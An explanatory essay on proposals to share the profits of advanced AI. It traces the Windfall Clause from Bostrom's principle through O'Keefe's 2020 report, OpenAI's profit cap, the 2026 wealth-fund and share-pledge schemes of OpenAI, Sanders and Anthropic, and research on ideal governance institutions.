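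Researchers still work on the large questions, most of which remain unanswered. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI. Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked in all of longtermist AI governance in 2022, so the number working on basic questions may not have fallen, even if their share of the field did. Both figures are rough, and the two groups differ slightly.

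Some of this work has also moved into AI companies. In June 2026, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a report on how AI might develop from human-level AGI to superintelligence. Garfinkel had asked for a map of such paths nine years earlier, when he and Dafoe were discussing drafts of Flynn's post.

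## The Windfall Clause, a promise to share extreme profits

Flynn thought most policy proposals for advanced AI were premature, but he, Garfinkel and Dafoe helped work out one in detail. Under this proposal, the Windfall Clause, an AI company would promise in a binding contract to share extreme profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues set out a possible design, the legal case for it, and replies to more than a dozen objections. They were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause, but thought it promising enough to investigate further.

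### Bostrom's principle and the case for an early promise

Bostrom coined the term "windfall clause" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed a "common good principle", by which people would develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only for the benefit of all humanity. Under this principle, a company could still keep all its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and promise to share anything above it with everyone. Bostrom thought this promise would cost a company almost nothing, because its profits would be extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling.

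Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did not pursue it for several years, because they did not know whether directors could legally give away so much of their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe studied that question as an intern there in 2018, concluded that directors could, and went on to lead the wider project. He described the project's history in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

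The group considered a future in which AI does most work more cheaply than people can, and a few companies earn most of the proceeds. Poor countries might suffer most, since AI could close off the usual route to development, which relies on cheap labour. The group thought this outcome plausible enough to prepare for, though it did not predict it. In *FHI Report*, his announcement on the EA Forum, O'Keefe added the longtermist argument that even if advanced AI kills nobody, using it mainly to serve one company's shareholders could make the long-term future much worse than it might have been.

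Companies would have to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits because, as Dafoe had argued, it is easier to commit while nobody knows who will have to pay. People can also discuss how to share the money more calmly before some are very rich and others resentful. O'Keefe compared this to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. He suggested that people who did not know whether their country would industrialise early or late would have wanted to share the gains of the industrial revolution more equally.

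### What a company would owe

The 2020 report measures a company's annual profits, before income tax, as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of all countries. A fixed sum would be less suitable because advanced AI could make the economy grow very fast, and a profit that looks extraordinary today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. The group offered these illustrative rates:

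| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 to 100 percent | 50 percent |

As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. A company whose profits equal 2 percent of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percentage point, 1 percent of the next 0.9 points, and 20 percent of the remaining 1 point. That comes to 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of the company's profits.

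When the report appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company that would have owed anything. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output. The group found no company in history that had reached 1 percent, the level at which they began calling profits a windfall. They included small payments below that level so that companies would get used to paying and the bodies receiving the money could practise spending it. Early payments would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it had never seriously meant the promise.

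O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he might prefer a trigger based on a company's market value. A company can lower its reported profits by spending more, but it seldom wants to lower its share price. With that trigger, however, a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

The group also estimated the cost of signing, in 2010 dollars. They imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when world output might be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Allowing for the low probability and the long wait, they valued the promise at $649 million in 2019, about 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The comparison is rough, since Gilead's figure covers one year and the estimate covers the whole commitment. The group also reduced each payment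 by 10 percent for every year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.

Either sum is small for a large technology company, but by the group's own method the promise would cost about $170 billion once a company had a 10 percent chance of the same profits starting in ten years. The group acknowledged that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign, and considered the project urgent for that reason.

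### The legal case and the reasons to sign

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so O'Keefe and colleagues examined whether they could legally promise to give away extreme profits. They concentrated on the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Delaware courts rarely overrule a decision that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and no conflict of interest. The courts accept that a charitable gift can benefit a company by earning it goodwill, but they expect the gift to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, which was 10 percent of taxable income.

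In the main Delaware case, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court let a company fund a museum that bore a director's name. The two sides disputed whether the gift was 7 percent of the company's net income or more than twice that, and the court approved it without deciding which figure was correct.

Payments under the clause could go well above 10 percent of profits, but the group argued that courts should judge the directors' decision by its expected cost when they made it. They compared the clause to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he eventually gained more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. In hindsight that looks like absurdly high pay, but the grant was probably reasonable at the time. Shareholders would also have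 only three years to sue after a company signed the clause.

This is a fairly strong argument for a company that signs early, although the group accepted that a court might not follow precedent for such an unusual contract. It would not help directors who already expected a windfall, because the promise would no longer be cheap. The group also looked briefly at China, where company law encourages corporate giving, but it had no expert on Chinese law.

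A company might sign to win over customers, employees and governments. Skilled AI researchers were scarce, and staff at Google and Microsoft had recently protested against some uses of their work, so a public promise might help with recruitment. It could also make governments less inclined to seize the company or tax it heavily. A partial precedent comes from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

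These benefits would begin as soon as a company signed, while the costs would come decades later, if at all. But a company can get much of the same goodwill from an ordinary donation or a vague statement of principle. The clause is more attractive only if the public and employees can distinguish it from these alternatives and care about the difference.

### Enforcement, evasion and investors

A company that owes $488 billion a year has reason to spend nearly that much on avoiding the payment. It would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten the officials responsible for enforcing the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, and making the company pay the other side's legal fees. They also suggested giving the recipients part-ownership of the company and access to any AI that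 would help it in court. They admitted that these measures would not be enough if the rule of law broke down, and that one project could not prevent that.

Even a working court needs an effective remedy if a company breaks its promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that satisfactory remedies are lacking. It was part of a planned study of seven common-law countries and regions, which its author shelved in 2023 because of other work.

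The group had more specific answers to the ways a company might hide or move its profits. If it shifted them to a subsidiary, the contract could count the profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. If it tried to pay everything out to shareholders first, it would be limited by the rule that dividends must come from what is left after a company's debts, including its debt under the clause. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. This last answer works less well if the sale happens early, when the price is still low, and it does not cover employees who leave to found a rival.

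Investors might prefer companies that had not signed, which would handicap the more public-spirited companies in a race to build advanced AI. The group proposed letting a company pay in shares and sell new shares with a stronger claim on any windfall. Larks, a commenter on *FHI Report* who had worked as an equity analyst, found this unconvincing. A company that hands over a billion dollars' worth of shares can buy back the same amount for cash, so the form of payment makes little difference. And if new shares escape the clause, a start-up can keep issuing them until the original shares, which carry the promise, make up perhaps 1 percent of the company. O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured a special class of low-value shares, which the company would issue when it signed and place in a trust.

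Larks also argued that the clause would discourage investment and so make everyone poorer in the long run. An investment that returns 20 percent before tax would return only 5 percent after a 25 percent corporate tax and a 50 percent donation. That top donation rate applies only to profits above 10 percent of world output. At the 20 percent donation rate, the investor would still get 11 percent. O'Keefe agreed that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this harm.

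### Control of the money, and taxation as an alternative

The 2020 report sketches three ways to distribute the money. One is a fund whose managers, experts in fields such as public health and economics, would pay for the projects that do the most good. Another is a Windfall Trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe was enthusiastic about the trust and suggested dividing it into smaller trusts of perhaps 100,000 people each. The third would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

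The designs have to balance doing the most good against giving everyone a say. Experts might do more good with each dollar, but billions of people would have no vote on how it was spent. To guard against corruption, the group proposed requiring several managers to approve each grant and giving an outside party the legal right to sue managers who misused the money.

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks argued in 2023 that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers. If they gained influence over money that would otherwise go to shareholders, they would have more reason to race for it. This criticism applies less to the trust, which would put the money beyond managers' reach, than to other parts of the report. The group wanted to let companies influence the spending so that they would be more willing to sign, and suggested that AI companies might have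 seats on the board of the third scheme. The group acknowledged that the clause would also leave control of the AI itself in private hands.

Many people asked O'Keefe why governments should not just tax the profits. He and his colleagues agreed that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that companies might be more likely to pay them. But a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, and the companies most likely to earn a windfall were in a few rich countries. Persuading a handful of companies also seemed easier than persuading even one parliament, let alone all of them. *Democratising AI* (2023) presented the clause as a middle-ground way to share AI profits, since taxes might not be enough if a few companies monopolised the windfall.

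A tax could still replace the clause later. *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter conference paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested releasing companies from their promise if taxes and donations together became unreasonably high. The 2020 report adds that a well-designed global tax should take precedence over the clause, but a poor national one should not. Someone, perhaps an independent international panel, would have to judge whether a tax qualified. But the clause might make a good tax less likely. Larks pointed out that the group offered it to companies as protection against taxation while telling critics that governments would remain free to tax. O'Keefe replied that both were true, since the clause could not legally prevent a tax but might reduce political demand for one.

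### A mathematical test

The group designed the clause to share wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether the clause could also make AI development safer. They added it to an existing mathematical model of an AI race. Each company has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

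Enmity is a number that measures how much a company minds losing. If it is 0.5, the company considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The higher the enmity, the more safety a company will sacrifice to win.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a share of the prize, *τ*. The companies may value donations less than money they keep, and the model represents this by another number, *d*. If *d* is 0.2, a company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, since everyone gets some satisfaction from the donations. This has the same effect on the companies' choices as reducing enmity:

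effective enmity = enmity × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by effective enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, safety without a clause is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the companies pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents, effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 28 percent. The winner gives up part of the prize, but the expected value of winning still rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because disaster is much less likely.

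In the model, the clause takes effect only if every company signs, so each company compares the outcome if all join with the outcome if none do. Bova and colleagues first looked at companies that sign before knowing who is ahead. In a typical race between two companies, their formulas give a disaster risk of about 23 percent. A promise to give away the whole prize removes that risk, and both companies gain by joining if they value a donated dollar at roughly 60 cents or more.

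Companies join more readily when the race is more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the risk rises to about 45 percent, and joining becomes worthwhile if they value a donated dollar at only 33 cents. At that level, they would prefer that a rival won and kept the money than win and donate it themselves, but they still join because not joining is so dangerous. Higher enmity and more closely matched capabilities have a similar effect.

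Companies might also try to leave once they learned who was ahead. Bova and colleagues found that this would seldom be a problem. Some version of the clause benefits the leader as long as it values a donated dollar at 50 cents, unless it is so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway. The leader would often want to weaken a strong early promise, but would still usually prefer it to no promise. In some very dangerous races, however, companies find it harder to agree on a clause after they know their positions.

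These results depend heavily on how much companies care about the donations. If a company cares only about its own profits, *d* is 1, the clause does not change effective enmity, and the company has no reason to sign. Even 50 or 60 cents is a lot to expect from a business with shareholders. The pledges that make the race safe are also much larger than those in the 2020 report. In the example above, a pledge of 10 percent, about what a company earning 2 percent of world output would owe, reduces the chance of disaster only from 60 to 56 percent.

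Requiring every company to sign solves a problem in the model, but in practice a single refusal would prevent the agreement. A reader of the 2020 announcement had already suggested that companies could sign together, as insurance against a rival's victory. O'Keefe feared that such a deal might violate antitrust law.

### What became of the proposal

In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that the group had pitched the clause informally at a few places and received generally positive reactions. GovAI intended to make it a flagship project with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. OpenAI helped pay for the 2020 report, and O'Keefe was working there when it came out. But no AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause.

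Katya Klinova, whom O'Keefe and colleagues had thanked in their report, led the Partnership on AI's Shared Prosperity Initiative. The initiative's 2021 agenda proposed that AI companies commit to measurable targets for the number of good jobs in the economy. In 2023, the initiative published guidelines to help developers and employers judge how a particular AI system would affect workers. This work deals with harm that could occur long before any company earned profits equal to 1 percent of world output, but it does not cover who should receive such profits.

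Discussion of the clause itself continued at a low level. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page lists seven posts from 2020 to 2024, the last of them about sharing the benefits of AI between countries.

OpenAI's profit cap came closest to putting the idea into practice. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit, which governed the company. This was stricter than the Windfall Clause in one respect, because investors would keep nothing above their limit, whereas the clause takes at most half of any additional profit. O'Keefe considered the two similar in many ways and hoped that other companies would experiment with such structures.

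OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose) with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It also received about 26 percent of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rises far enough. The foundation's holding is an early example of the approach behind the wealth funds and share pledges of 2026.

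Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees in May that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This explanation is incomplete, because if competition makes an enormous windfall less likely for any one company, it also lowers the expected cost of promising to give the windfall away. The difficulty Larks had described in 2020 probably mattered more, since OpenAI needed vast sums from investors who could put their money into uncapped rivals.

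The foundation gained a stake that is valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but it lost most of the extreme profits the cap was meant to capture. Under the cap, the non-profit would have received every additional dollar once investors had reached their limits, compared with about 26 cents through its initial stake under the new arrangement. The non-profit was the cap's main beneficiary and agreed to the change, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan without blocking it. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected a company to challenge its promise in court or hide its profits, but OpenAI needed to do neither, because the body entitled to the money was part of the same organisation.

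## Public wealth funds and share pledges by AI companies in 2026

On 6 April 2026, about five months after removing the cap on its investors' profits, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies for the benefit of the American public. Within seven months, OpenAI had discussed giving some of its shares to such a fund, a US senator had proposed taking half of the biggest AI companies into public ownership, and Anthropic had pledged part of its stock.

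### OpenAI's fund and its offer of shares

OpenAI's fund would give every American citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no shares. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund would invest in a handful of assets and pay the returns directly to people. In a passage quoted by Futurism, a technology news site, OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first assets would come from. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses to them.

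By then OpenAI was also in talks with the Trump administration about donating 1 to 5 percent of its equity, according to Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans*. Miller compared the plan to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a dividend from oil. Sam Altman wanted every leading AI company to give 5 percent, with dividends going to the government and citizens, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical blog post about a *Financial Times* report of the offer.

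Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Five percent of a company that size is $75 billion, or about $220 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 percent of their value each year, each person would get about $9 a year. Several companies would have to contribute, and grow many times over, before such payments could replace much of anyone's wages.

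### Sanders's bill for a half share

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further on 1 June, when he proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The fund would own half of the big AI companies. On the calculation above, half of Anthropic alone would be worth $750 billion, or about $2,200 per American. If the bill became law, the companies would have to take part.

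Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the trillions of dollars AI may generate should improve everyone's lives instead of making the richest people richer. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), he notes that the idea of public stakes in AI companies is not original, quoting OpenAI's proposal and an earlier one from Anthropic for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." But the companies had endorsed public funds without agreeing to a particular share, and the half that Sanders proposes is ten times the most that OpenAI was reported to be offering.

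Larks had objected that the Windfall Clause would discourage investment, and that objection applies more strongly to the bill. The clause takes half of a company's profits only above 10 percent of world output, whereas the government's half share would reduce what investors receive from the first dollar of profit. The bill could not discourage investments already made, but anyone funding the next AI company would have to consider whether the government might take half of it too.

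A public fund that owned half of an AI company's shares might also control the company, depending on how its votes are allocated. The Windfall Clause would have left control in private hands. At Anthropic, a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). The ordinary shares carry the other 49.9 percent, so a public fund with half of them would have about a quarter of the vote unless the law also changed the company's charter.

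### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before the company's initial public offering. It committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

Anthropic gave only examples of how the fund might spend its money. The fund might make large donations to established charities or pay "specific populations" directly. The money could help workers whose jobs AI makes less secure, a problem Anthropic had already committed $200 million to address. The fund is not allowed to use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

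The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. American law requires private foundations, but not LLCs, to distribute at least 5 percent of their endowments each year. An LLC can also pay individuals in ways that a charity cannot, and it has to disclose less. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when the shares reach a public charity, as experts told Pollard and Grantham-Philips.

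This structure makes the initial pledge less costly than it looks. A company that Anthropic controls keeps the shares, or the money from selling them, until the fund gives them away. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more a plan for the future than a gift now.

The fund will probably have to sell shares to raise much money, because Anthropic is unlikely to pay large dividends soon. The company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year, according to Zinner. The fund might need years to sell its shares without depressing the price, since its initial $75 billion stake is nearly as large as the public offering, which raised about $81 billion before the banks running it took up extra shares.

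Anthropic says the fund and its earlier pledges together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good. Much of this is outside the fund. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. That is about 7.5 percent of the company, or 1.5 times the fund's initial stake. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares with non-voting stock.

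### How large Anthropic's share could become

The phrase "every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline" could mean that each step is 50% of the company's value at the previous step, or 50% of the original baseline. Under the first reading, the second step comes at 2.25 times the baseline, the third at about 3.4 times and the fifth at about 7.6 times. Under the second, the steps come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on.

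Let *m* be the company's value divided by the baseline, and suppose that the board adds the full 2 percent at every step. The fund's share, in percent, is then:

with compounding: 5 + 2 × (the whole number of steps in ln *m* / ln 1.5)

without compounding: 5 + 2 × (the whole number of steps in (*m* − 1) / 0.5)

After a tenfold rise, the first formula gives 5 steps and a share of 15 percent, while the second gives 18 steps and a share of 41 percent.

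| Company's value relative to the baseline | Fund's share if steps compound | Fund's share if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 1.5 | 7 percent | 7 percent |
| 2 | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| 5 | 11 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 | 15 percent | 41 percent |
| 25 | 19 percent | 101 percent |

The last row is a good reason to prefer the compounding interpretation, because without compounding the formula would eventually give the fund more than 100 percent of the company. Anthropic could also avoid that result by setting a maximum, or the board could stop adding shares. If the board never adds any, the fund's stake stays at 5 percent however much the company grows. These figures assume that Anthropic does not dilute the fund's stake by issuing shares to others.

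With compounding, the fund receives a growing proportion of each gain. Suppose the company is worth 100 at the baseline, so the fund holds 5. At the first step, the company is worth 150 and the fund holds 7 percent of it, or 10.5. The fund has received 5.5 of the 50 that the company gained, or 11 percent. At the fifth step, it receives 19 percent of the gain. This resembles the rising rates of the Windfall Clause, although the fund's share starts at a much lower level of success and rises more slowly.

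The baseline also matters. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026. If that is the baseline, the IPO alone roughly completed the first step, and a tenfold rise would bring the company's value to $10 trillion. If the baseline is the IPO value, a tenfold rise would bring it to $15 trillion.

### Who would control Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced the fund without saying who would oversee it or receive the money, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted. The company promised to give more details in the following months. On 22 November, after the IPO, Pollard still described Anthropic as planning to dedicate the 5 percent.

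Stockholder approval may not be much of an obstacle, because the founders' special share gives them a majority of the general vote. They could approve the fund alone if Anthropic put it to an ordinary vote after the IPO. The board's discretion over later additions to the fund matters more, since most of the fund's eventual holding could depend on it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to protect Anthropic's public mission, elects four of the company's seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 10 November, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. A board with a majority chosen by such trustees may be more willing to give shares away than one chosen entirely by investors. But existing trustees appoint new ones, and the people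 the fund is meant to help have no vote at any stage.

The law also gives the board a lot of freedom. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. That status makes a large gift easier to defend in court than it would have been for the ordinary companies that O'Keefe and colleagues considered in 2020, but it does not oblige the directors to make one. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

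### Objections to the schemes and replies to them

Some critics think the companies are mainly trying to improve their reputations. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* presents Altman's offer as an attempt to avoid a backlash and please the Trump administration. Axios reported growing populist discontent about the consequences of AI, so there was some political pressure.

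Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues that readers should be wary of OpenAI's motives but take its proposal seriously, because it is more comprehensive than anything the government has produced. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected companies to sign the Windfall Clause partly to win goodwill, so a desire for good publicity is not an objection to their approach. The problem arises if a company gets the goodwill without giving anything up, which a binding commitment would prevent better than an optional one.

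The blog post also argues that 5 percent must be either hype or far too little, because the shares will be worth much less than the companies suggest if AI does not transform the economy, and may not cover the damage if it does. The post adds that the incentives are perverse. For example, a government that depends on AI dividends loses money when it restricts an AI company, which could make it a more lenient regulator. This danger grows with the size of the stake, so it is more serious for Sanders's bill than for OpenAI's offer. Ordinary corporate taxes create some of the same conflict because they also depend on profits.

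Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand tested programmes such as unemployment insurance. But OpenAI also proposed fast-response safety net programmes in the same paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), and higher capital gains taxes on top earners, according to The Decoder.

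A risky fund may also suit its purpose fairly well. If AI companies become extremely profitable by replacing workers, the fund will be worth most when people most need the money. It would work less well if competition between AI companies drove down prices, because people could then lose their jobs without the companies making large profits. Lower prices would help consumers, but might not be enough for a person with no income. A fund that also held shares in businesses that use AI would give better protection.

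Phil Buchanan, who leads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's pledge but found it too abstract to judge. He advised the fund to support existing effective charities and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed business success had made them wise about philanthropy.

### Comparison with the Windfall Clause

The schemes of 2026 revive the aim of the 2020 proposal, but they differ from it and from one another in several ways.

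| Scheme | What it would share | Who would benefit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | A rising share of extreme profits | People worldwide | Binding contract once a company signs |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Returns on a fund of unspecified size | US citizens | A suggestion to policymakers |
| OpenAI's offer to the government | 1 to 5 percent of its equity | US government and citizens | Under discussion in June 2026 |
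| Sanders's bill | Half of the big AI companies | The American public | Compulsory if it becomes law |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of its shares, with optional additions | Undecided | A pledge that needs stockholder approval |

Only Sanders's bill would be as hard for a company to escape as a signed Windfall Clause. Anthropic's board will decide on later contributions, and the company will own the body that decides when to give anything away.

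Pledging shares instead of profits makes evasion harder. O'Keefe had considered a trigger based on market value for the same reason. Shares are also valuable well before a company earns 0.1 percent of world output, the level at which the clause's payments would start, so the public gains something even if the company is only moderately successful.

However, shares capture less of the profits from an extreme success than the clause would. If the fund held 15 percent of Anthropic and the company grew tenfold, the fund would still have a claim on about 15 percent of the profits. Under the clause's illustrative rates from 2020, a company would owe 15 percent of its profits when they reached nearly 4 percent of world output, and the proportion would keep rising towards 50 percent as profits grew. Sam Manning and Saffron Huang had already argued for moving beyond the clause towards "predistribution",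 which means giving people assets and opportunities early instead of taking money from the winners later.

O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted companies to sign earlier, while a windfall was still very unlikely. By late 2026, nobody could be sure which company would earn the most from AI, but the leading candidates were obvious and already extremely valuable. Anthropic's initial pledge therefore has a market value of $75 billion, whereas the 2020 report valued its imaginary company's promise at $649 million.

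Anthropic announced its pledge before it sold shares to the public. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said that the announcement helped investors "know what they're buying". Larks had feared that investors would avoid a company that promised to give away its profits, but Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion from the IPO and a concurrent private sale, including about $2 billion that went to existing stockholders. This is some evidence that a pledge of a few percent does not deter investors. It is weaker evidence about a larger or stricter commitment, since buyers knew that the board could decline to add more.

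### Sharing benefits outside the United States

None of these schemes guarantees anything to people outside the United States. OpenAI's fund and Sanders's bill are for Americans. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, said in October that he would give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" the following year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in its April paper that solutions must eventually be global, as The Decoder reported, but its wealth fund does not provide for that.

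A US fund could exclude a call-centre worker in Manila whose job an American model had replaced. O'Keefe and colleagues had seen the same weakness in national taxes.

Anthropic's fund is the most likely of the schemes to reach such a person, because its choice of beneficiaries is still open. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in May that she expected the company's success to help "everyone around the world" share in AI's prosperity. But $75 billion is only about $9 for each person on Earth, so an equal payment to everyone would achieve little, and the fund could do much more for the poorest people by concentrating on them.

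Research on the subject has grown since 2024. GovAI's 2025 paper on sharing AI's benefits between countries distinguishes three things rich countries and companies could share: the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power; access to finished AI systems; and the money AI earns. Access can be useful soon, but it does little for people without electricity or internet, and it can spread dangerous capabilities. Sharing money avoids both problems, though a country that receives only money still depends on foreign companies for the technology. The wealth funds of 2026 all share money. Anthropic separately offers nonprofits and scientific institutions discounted access to its Claude models.

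For people in poor countries, the most immediate prospect of sharing in AI wealth is donations from people who own AI shares. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the valuations of the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended donations. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money to become available for global health work.

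GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been preparing for a similar increase. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so the charity has secured investment to supply many more phones, at about $15 each. Much of any increase will have to wait, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thought the urgency around AI might make these donors quicker to give.

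## Research on which institutions should govern a world with advanced AI

People can receive income from an AI fund without having any say over AI. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe placed the question of who should have that say under "ideal governance", the research cluster on values and institutions. Few people worked on the question until 2025 and 2026, when Bostrom and researchers at Forethought published detailed designs for such institutions.

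### Dafoe's questions about values and institutions

Dafoe wanted researchers to find out what publics, governments, companies and cultural groups want from AI, and which principles they could all accept. Because people's values change, he also looked for principles that could change with them and prevent large mistakes in the meantime. Security and autonomy both seemed crucial to him, but they conflict, because security might require a central authority that can inspect any AI project and shut it down, while autonomy requires leaving people and countries free to run their own affairs.

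An authority that strong would be worth seizing, and Dafoe worried that a dictator might capture it or that a majority might use it to oppress everyone else. Countries already guard against these dangers with free elections, independent courts, divided powers and constitutional rights. He advised the field to recruit the political scientists who study such protections instead of reinventing their subject.

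Research on ideal governance sets aside what today's governments would accept, but Dafoe still wanted designs that powerful people would have reason to support and keep. He thought that if researchers could find one, the remaining problem would be how to reach it from the present. He also wanted a simple, attractive picture of what cooperation could bring. If advanced AI could make everyone vastly better off, rivals would be foolish to raise the risk of disaster by fighting over their relative shares.

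### Twelve desiderata for superintelligence

The most systematic early work on these questions is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), in which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn list twelve desiderata, or qualities that a good policy should have. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who start from very different positions, rather than deriving everything from one political ideology.

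They called this a vector field approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point on a map. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows how the special circumstances that superintelligence would create should change the views of someone who holds that position. Suppose those circumstances mean that everyone should give economic equality the same amount of extra weight. A socialist and a libertarian will still disagree about equality, but both should care about it more than before.

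Bostrom and colleagues argued that in a sufficiently rich world, how generous the rich are matters less than whether they are generous at all. They called the requirement that this generosity not be zero "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Their example was poverty relief in a world economy about 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, which would take about six doublings. Five percent of that economy's output would pay every person $40,000 a year, so someone who opposes a basic income today because it costs too much would have much less reason to oppose it then.

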